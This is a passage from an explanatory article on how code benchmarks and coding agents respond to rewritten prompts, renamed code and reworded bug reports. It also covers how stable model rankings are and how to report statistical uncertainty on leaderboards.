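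They changed each project in three ways:

- **Imports:** a file that used a library directly now reaches it through a chain of four intermediate files.
- **File names:** the file that needs fixing gets a new name. A folder with the old name takes its place and loads the renamed file, and nearby lie near-copies with small errors, which the program never uses.
- **Constants:** fixed values move out of the code into separate data files.

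The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop, from 75.2% to 63.2%, while GPT-4.1 lost more than half of its successes. The agents opened an average of 13 files per task instead of five. Each of the three changes lowered success on its own, and combining them lowered it most.

Li and colleagues checked that existing tests still passed after the changes. They also applied the reference fix before rewriting each project and confirmed that the bug's tests then passed, so every variant had a solution. However, few real projects contain faulty copies of a file next to the original. The 17-point fall measures how agents cope with a misleading layout, not the effect of an unfamiliar coding style.

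The comparison suggests that agents cope well with odd code once they have found it. In every variant, Mahmud and colleagues also rewrote the files that needed fixing but kept their names, locations and imports, and success fell by only about two points. In a related exercise, Li and colleagues asked agents to restore a missing link in one of the import chains. GPT-5 succeeded 11% of the time, and 82% after reading a general description of how the projects had changed. The description didn't say which file to edit. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the layout, which a new programmer on a team could ask a colleague about.

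### Renaming everything

Agents can also use names to find code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of rewrite on SWE-bench Verified, separately and then together, and averaged each result over three variants per task.

| Rewrite | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Bug report reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
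| Names changed across the project | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions and classes reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Changing the names did the most harm for every model. The program splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently in the code, the file paths and the bug report, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The files on disk keep their old names, and a translator between the agent and the project converts names in both directions.

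Chen and colleagues attribute the drops to memorization. SWE-bench uses popular public projects, and an agent that knows Django, a widely used web framework, can go straight to the right file. With the original names, an agent fixed one Django bug in 37 actions. With all four rewrites, it took 217 actions to reach the same patch. In a separate test, models received small parts of a bug report and no code. On more than 65% of the tasks, they produced details that weren't in the prompt, such as the name of the affected file.

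The rewrites may also lower success because the new names are misleading, even to an agent that has never seen the project. `Ledger`, for example, is a poor word for a database query. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the rewrites. On SWE-bench Verified, it had solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the rewrites. The same drop here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it. The number of actions is better evidence, because it rose by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones. Familiarity probably explains part of the fall in success, but the experiment is too small to show how much.

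In a master's thesis from Delft, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) used more sensible names and found no general fall in success rates. Drăgoi had GPT-5 mini suggest names that suited each class, method and variable, and changed about 900 names per task. Some variants also had rewritten loops and conditions or reordered methods. Claude Code's success rate rose on the rewritten projects, and both it and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tended to explore more. But the study has only 25 tasks from two Java projects, and results varied so much between runs that Drăgoi concludes only that the agents are "most likely robust" in practice. A study this small could easily miss a fall of six points, like those from renaming in the table.

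### Does feedback protect against rewrites?

Drăgoi suggests that agents hold up better than models that answer once because they can run the code and correct their mistakes. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of feedback directly in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*. Their system translates programs from C to Rust, compiles the translation, then runs both versions on many random inputs and looks for differences. If either check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

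They tested 50 C files, 30 of them internal automotive code that should not have been in the models' training data. With GPT-4o mini, pass@5 was 69% when the model had a single try in each run. One round of feedback raised it to 78%, and three more rounds raised it only to 79%. On the first try, GPT-4o mini's pass@1 was about 50% higher than that of Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, but with feedback it was only 13% higher.

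The researchers then applied 51 kinds of rewrite to the C code, from new comments and variable names to reordered conditions. Most had little effect on GPT-4o mini. The clear exception was having a language model move blocks of code into new functions. Averaged over random sets of 20 rewrites, pass@5 without feedback was one percentage point lower than on the original code, and with feedback it was practically the same. This agrees with the idea that feedback protects against rewrites, but the drop without feedback was too small to test the idea well.

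Weiss and colleagues also report robust pass@k, ReCode's name for its worst-case score, but they compute it differently. They take the lowest pass@5 among 20 versions of the code, so the model gets five runs at each version and doesn't have to solve every version in the same round. The gap between the worst and best versions was wide. They argue that the worst case matters when nobody can check the result, whereas a system with a reliable check can try several versions and keep one that works. This approach raised pass@5 by up to 9%.

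That gain may come mostly from extra attempts rather than from rewriting. Trying 20 versions takes many more attempts than running the original five times, and extra attempts help even without rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 44 of the 50 unchanged files at least once in 20 runs. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts.

The translation system also has an advantage over an agent that fixes bugs, because the check that guides its repairs also determines whether it has succeeded. On SWE-bench, the agent can run the project's existing tests and write its own, but it can't see the tests used to grade its patch. It can also misread the feedback it gets, as Kimi's mistake with Pytest shows.

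### Rewriting the bug report

The second row of the table above comes from the best available test of rewording a bug report without changing the code. Chen and colleagues had one language model paraphrase and reorder the report and remove unnecessary details, such as some names from the code. A second model checked that the rewrite kept every condition and sent it back if something was missing. A software engineer then reviewed the result.

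The rewording left the success rates of GPT 5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini unchanged. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's success rate fell by two points, which is within the range of chance, but it took a third more actions. In a smaller test with questions about a codebase instead of bugs, the rewording changed the average score by less than 0.1 points out of 100 for both models tested.

This fits the earlier finding that rewording has little effect on models when a prompt contains the same information more than once. An agent can consult the whole project, so even if the report describes an error in different words, the agent can still reproduce the error and trace it to its source. However, the checks ensured that the reworded reports were complete and clearly written, so the test provides little evidence about hurried reports with typos or missing steps.

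A bug report's content probably matters more than its phrasing. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) classified every sentence in 441 SWE-bench Verified bug reports, for example as a description of the error, steps to reproduce it or a suggested fix, and compared these labels with the success of three models. Agents did best with reports that narrowed down where to look and what to change. The study can't prove cause and effect because it compares different bugs, and those that are easy to locate may also be easy to fix.

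Rewording a bug report could still hurt an agent earlier, when it searches for the files it needs to change. *CRCA-Context* shortens the reports in SWE-bench Lite, turns them into bullet points or adds distracting text, and tests whether search methods still find those files. It doesn't test whether an agent then fixes the bug. An agent that misses the right file on its first search can search again, so a lower score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that agents fix fewer bugs.

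## How much do model rankings change?

People mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, so a fall in pass rates matters most to them if it changes the ranking. Rewriting the prompts could change which model has the highest pass rate. The pass rates of the models that solve the most tasks also may not be the ones that fall least when the wording changes. Readers can check both possibilities in ReCode's results for nine models, which are now only of historical interest.

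### Ranking ReCode's nine models

The table uses Wang and colleagues' published HumanEval docstring results, with pass rates converted to numbers of tasks. Each model's rank is in parentheses, and tied models share the average of their ranks. For Robust Drop (RD) and Robust Relative (RR), the lowest value ranks first. "Python" marks the CodeGen versions specialized in Python, and "multi" marks those trained on several programming languages.

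| Model | Solved, original prompt | Solved, every variant | RD | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B Python | 50 (1) | 21 (1) | 58% (4) | 35% (9) |
| CodeGen-6B Python | 43 (2) | 17 (3) | 60% (5) | 27% (8) |
| CodeGen-2B Python | 38 (3) | 20 (2) | 47% (1) | 21% (7) |
| CodeGen-16B multi | 32 (4.5) | 16 (4) | 50% (2) | 19% (5.5) |
| CodeGen-6B multi | 32 (4.5) | 12 (5) | 63% (6) | 19% (5.5) |
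| InCoder-6B | 25 (6) | 11 (6) | 56% (3) | 16% (4) |
| CodeGen-2B multi | 23 (7) | 8 (7) | 65% (7) | 15% (2.5) |
| GPT-J | 20 (8) | 6 (8) | 70% (8) | 11% (1) |
| InCoder-1B | 17 (9) | 4 (9) | 76% (9) | 15% (2.5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it simplifies to

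ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbours out of nine swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/720, or 0.98. With ties, the short formula is only approximate. For the RR column it gives −0.95, while the exact value is −0.97.

These are the exact correlations with the order by ordinary pass rate, for the docstring results and two other sets of ReCode results:

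| | Robust Pass | RD | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings, HumanEval | 0.98 | 0.67 | −0.97 |
| Partial code, HumanEval | 0.94 | 0.32 | −1.00 |
| Docstrings, MBPP | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.95 |

Ranking by Robust Pass (RP) gives almost the same order as the ordinary pass rate, and the same model comes first in all three rows. Stronger models start with more solved tasks, and the best model here solved three times as many as the worst. Among the three Python versions of CodeGen, which are closer in ability, the smallest model ranks above the middle one by RP but below it by pass rate.

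RD is only loosely correlated with ability. Two unrelated rankings of nine models would have a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.67 about 5% of the time, and at least as far as 0.32 about 40% of the time. On partial code, GPT-J ranks eighth by pass rate but first by RD. However, all nine RDs there are between 68% and 77%, and a single task changes InCoder-1B's RD by three points, so the order depends on very small differences.

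### Why does Robust Relative reverse the order?

A weak model solves few tasks, so it can lose only a few when the wording changes. This explains only part of the reversal, because the model could also gain some of the many tasks it fails. In practice it gains very few. GPT-J failed 144 tasks with the original prompts and solved only about four of them on some variant, while CodeGen-16B failed 114 and solved about 29. These counts rest on the same assumption as the earlier CodeGen-16B example. Most of GPT-J's failures were probably on tasks too hard for it in any wording. Outcomes change on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and the stronger models in this group had more of those tasks.

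Wang and colleagues observe that RR rises with model size, from an average of 27.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen to 35.9% for the 16-billion version. They suggest that larger models may be overfitting. Based on the rankings, a simpler explanation may be that RR rises with the pass rate when pass rates are low.

This can't continue indefinitely, because a model that solves every task in every wording also has an RR of zero. Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval, so the strongest may well have the lowest RR.

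### Do average pass rates keep their order?

A leaderboard based on average pass rates would also have changed little in the studies of code models described so far. In *NLPerturbator*, the six open models rank in the same order before and after rewriting on both HumanEval and MBPP, even though three of them started within 0.7 percentage points of each other on HumanEval. The scores after rewriting are averages over 21 types of rewrite, so the order may have changed under some individual types. For agents working on whole repositories, Mahmud and colleagues found the same order by success rate in three of four comparisons, and the only swap was between models 0.2 points apart.

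*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) reports a more striking change on 100 programming problems in the style of the practice site LeetCode. With the original prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95% and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash about 83%. After a rewrite that changed the examples in the prompts, the older model scored 95.0% and the newer one 93.1%. The final gap is only about two problems, so it doesn't show that the older model had become better. It is more informative that the newer model lost a 12-point lead, but this happened almost entirely because the older model improved. Four of the five rewrites raised the older model's score, so the original prompts may have been unusually hard for it, or the rewrites may have made the problems easier.

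### Brittlebench's changed rankings

The best-known claim about unstable rankings comes from Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after each of 15 rewrites, and the order changed in 63% of cases. They tested prompts with only the question ("zero-shot") and prompts with a few solved examples before it ("few-shot"). The average rank correlation for a rewrite ranged from 0.63 for line breaks around a zero-shot prompt to 0.97 for split words in a few-shot prompt.

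With six models, any single swap counts as a changed order, and swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. The 63% therefore includes many small changes. A correlation of 0.63 is a larger change, because it is six or seven times as far below 1 as 0.94 is.

The rewrites that lower scores most do not always change the model rankings most. The table shows zero-shot results for four rewrites. Score drops are averaged over six benchmarks, and a negative drop means the score rose.

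| Rewrite | Fall for the six models, smallest to largest | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.1 to 9.3 points | 0.82 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.1 to 1.1 points | 0.91 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 4.6 to 21.6 points | 0.67 |
| Line breaks around the prompt | −0.4 to 8.1 points | 0.63 |

Typos lowered all six models' scores by similar amounts, so the rankings changed less than the size of the drops would suggest. Line breaks lowered scores by an average of only 2.4 points, but most of that drop came from one model, Llama 3.1-70B.

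The order is also much steadier when each model's scores are averaged over the benchmarks. In the published zero-shot averages, nine of the 15 rewrites leave the order of the six models unchanged, and each of the other six swaps one pair of neighbours. In four of those six cases the pair is Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, which were 1.7 points apart before rewriting. Someone choosing a model by its average over several benchmarks would therefore rarely have been misled, and would have been at less risk than someone relying on a single benchmark.

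These results provide little evidence about code, because the published scores for all six models come from the multiple-choice benchmarks. The rank correlations seem to be averages over seven tasks, since the printed decimals are consistent with an average of seven values but not six. The seventh task may come from counting the two parts of ARC, a science test, separately. It is unlikely to be HumanEval, a code benchmark, because Romanou and colleagues report HumanEval results for only two models, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen-32B.

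On HumanEval, Llama led with the original prompts and after every group of rewrites. Its lead grew from 10 to 22 points when the rewrites added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. When the rewrites damaged words, both models solved less than 2% of the tasks, so their order there is meaningless. On the math problems of GSM8K, Qwen led by 11 points with the original prompts but fell behind Llama in all three groups, although by only 0.4 points with damaged words. Two models are too few to tell whether code rankings are generally steadier than math rankings.

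### Could the swaps be due to chance?

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks that someone could have written. With a different sample, each model would get a slightly different score. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference. For a pass rate p on N tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

If a model passes 25% of HumanEval's 164 tasks, the standard error of its score is 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 32%. For two such models tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.8 points, so the scores would have to differ by more than nine points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

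In the ReCode table, models ranked next to each other differ by at most seven tasks, or 4.3 points. By this test, no two adjacent models are clearly different even before any rewriting, so a swap between them is weak evidence that the rewrites favoured one model.

Worst-case scoring narrows the gaps between models. The best and worst models are 33 tasks apart by ordinary pass rate but only 17 apart by RP, and the top two differ by one task. The standard error also shrinks, but only to about 2.5 points for the top models.

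RD is even less certain, because it uses only the tasks a model originally solved. CodeGen-2B Python lost 18 of its 38 tasks, and CodeGen-16B Python lost 29 of its 50. Their RDs differ by 10.6 points, with a standard error of about 11. Only pairs near opposite ends of the RD ranking, such as CodeGen-2B Python and InCoder-1B, differ by more than twice the standard error.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it doesn't show how the models would do on other tasks. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the two sources of error on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests how well models understand and predict what code does. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the error came from differences between answers to the same question. At 0.2, most came from the choice of questions, but the total error was about the same. Miller likewise advises against lowering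 the temperature just to reduce random variation.

Ranks also don't show how small the differences in score are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several wordings of its prompts. Scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model by several places. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between wordings, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart.

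### Why comparing models task by task is more precise

All nine ReCode models received the same tasks, so the calculation for separate sets of tasks overstates the uncertainty of the differences between them. If a set happens to contain many easy tasks, both models benefit and their difference hardly changes. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If b tasks were solved only by the first model and c only by the second, the standard error of the difference is

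√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Take the Python versions of CodeGen-6B and CodeGen-2B, which solved 43 and 38 tasks. The difference is five tasks, or 3.0 points, but its uncertainty depends on how many tasks both models solved, which ReCode's tables don't show. Here are three possibilities:

| Solved by both | Only by CodeGen-6B | Only by CodeGen-2B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 28 | 4.8 points |
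| 28 | 15 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 38 | 5 | 0 | 1.3 points |

The first row assumes that the two models' successes are unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't help. In the last row, the larger model solved everything that the smaller one did. Even then, the evidence is not conclusive, because if the models were equally good and chance decided which one solved each of the five tasks that only one of them solved, the same model would solve all five about 6% of the time.

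For typical pairs of models with pass rates near 50% on HumanEval, Sida Wang estimates that a difference must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, and eight points in a paired one, which uses task-by-task results. If evaluators also average many answers to each prompt, two to four points is enough. When task-by-task results aren't available, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule, about 20 of the 36 pairs in the ReCode table differ clearly in ordinary pass rate, but still no models next to each other in the ranking do.

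Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding false differences. With 36 pairs of equally good models, a test at the 5% level would be expected to find nearly two. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this in a published comparison of nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant, although MMLU has 14,042 questions, about 86 times as many as HumanEval. The answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

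The error in an average pass rate is easy to underestimate when many prompts are variants of the same task. ReCode's 38 docstring variants of 164 tasks make 6,232 prompts. Treating them as independent tasks would give a standard error of about 0.5 points at a pass rate of 25%. But variants of the same task tend to pass or fail together, and if they always did, the standard error would be 3.4 points. Miller measured the same effect on MGSM, a test that translates each of 250 math questions into several languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when each translation counted as a separate question and 1.62 when the calculation grouped translations of the same question.

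*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, together with all their paraphrases. RP avoids the problem because it already reduces each task to a single outcome.

### What should a leaderboard report?

A single pass rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge whether one model is more reliable than another. A code leaderboard should give at least four things:

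- **The ordinary pass rate** on the original prompts.
- **The worst-case pass rate**, so that readers can also calculate RD.
- **The variants**, including their number per task and preferably the prompts themselves.
- **The uncertainty**, both for each score and for the differences between models.

For ReCode's docstring test, the entry for CodeGen-16B Python could read "30.5% on original prompts (standard error 3.6), 12.8% on every variant (standard error 2.6), 164 tasks, 38 variants per task, greedy decoding". The entry for CodeGen-2B Python would have 23.2% and 12.2%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 2.6. Readers could then see that the larger model's lead falls from 7.3 percentage points on original prompts to 0.6 on every variant, and that neither lead is certain.

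Publishing the variants matters because the choice of prompts can decide the ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. The researchers could put any tested model first, including the one that had been last, by choosing a prompt for each model. This is an extreme case because one person controlled every model's prompt. But when they chose the best prompt for only one model and left the others at their defaults, that model still rose from fifth to third. A code leaderboard could reduce this risk by fixing the variants before testing any model.

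Error bars for individual models are useful but not sufficient for comparing them. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that a leaderboard with only average scores makes every difference look meaningful. Sida Wang adds that one error bar per model can't describe every comparison, because similar models succeed on the same tasks more often than dissimilar ones do. Wang therefore recommends that leaderboards publish results for each task, ideally with several answers per prompt, so that anyone can make paired comparisons. Miller suggests a separate table that gives, for each pair of models, the difference in scores, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores.

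Some code benchmarks already follow parts of this advice. ReCode covers the first three points, but its main tables have no error bars. Mahmud and colleagues give confidence intervals for agents, but for average rather than worst-case success. *CRUXEval* (2024) measured uncertainty before choosing its size of 800 examples. The choice of examples caused an error of about 1.5 points per model, compared with about 0.2 points from random variation between answers. The error from the choice of examples was usually smaller for differences between pairs of models. CRUXEval doesn't rewrite its questions, but a robustness benchmark could use the same procedure to decide how many tasks it needs.
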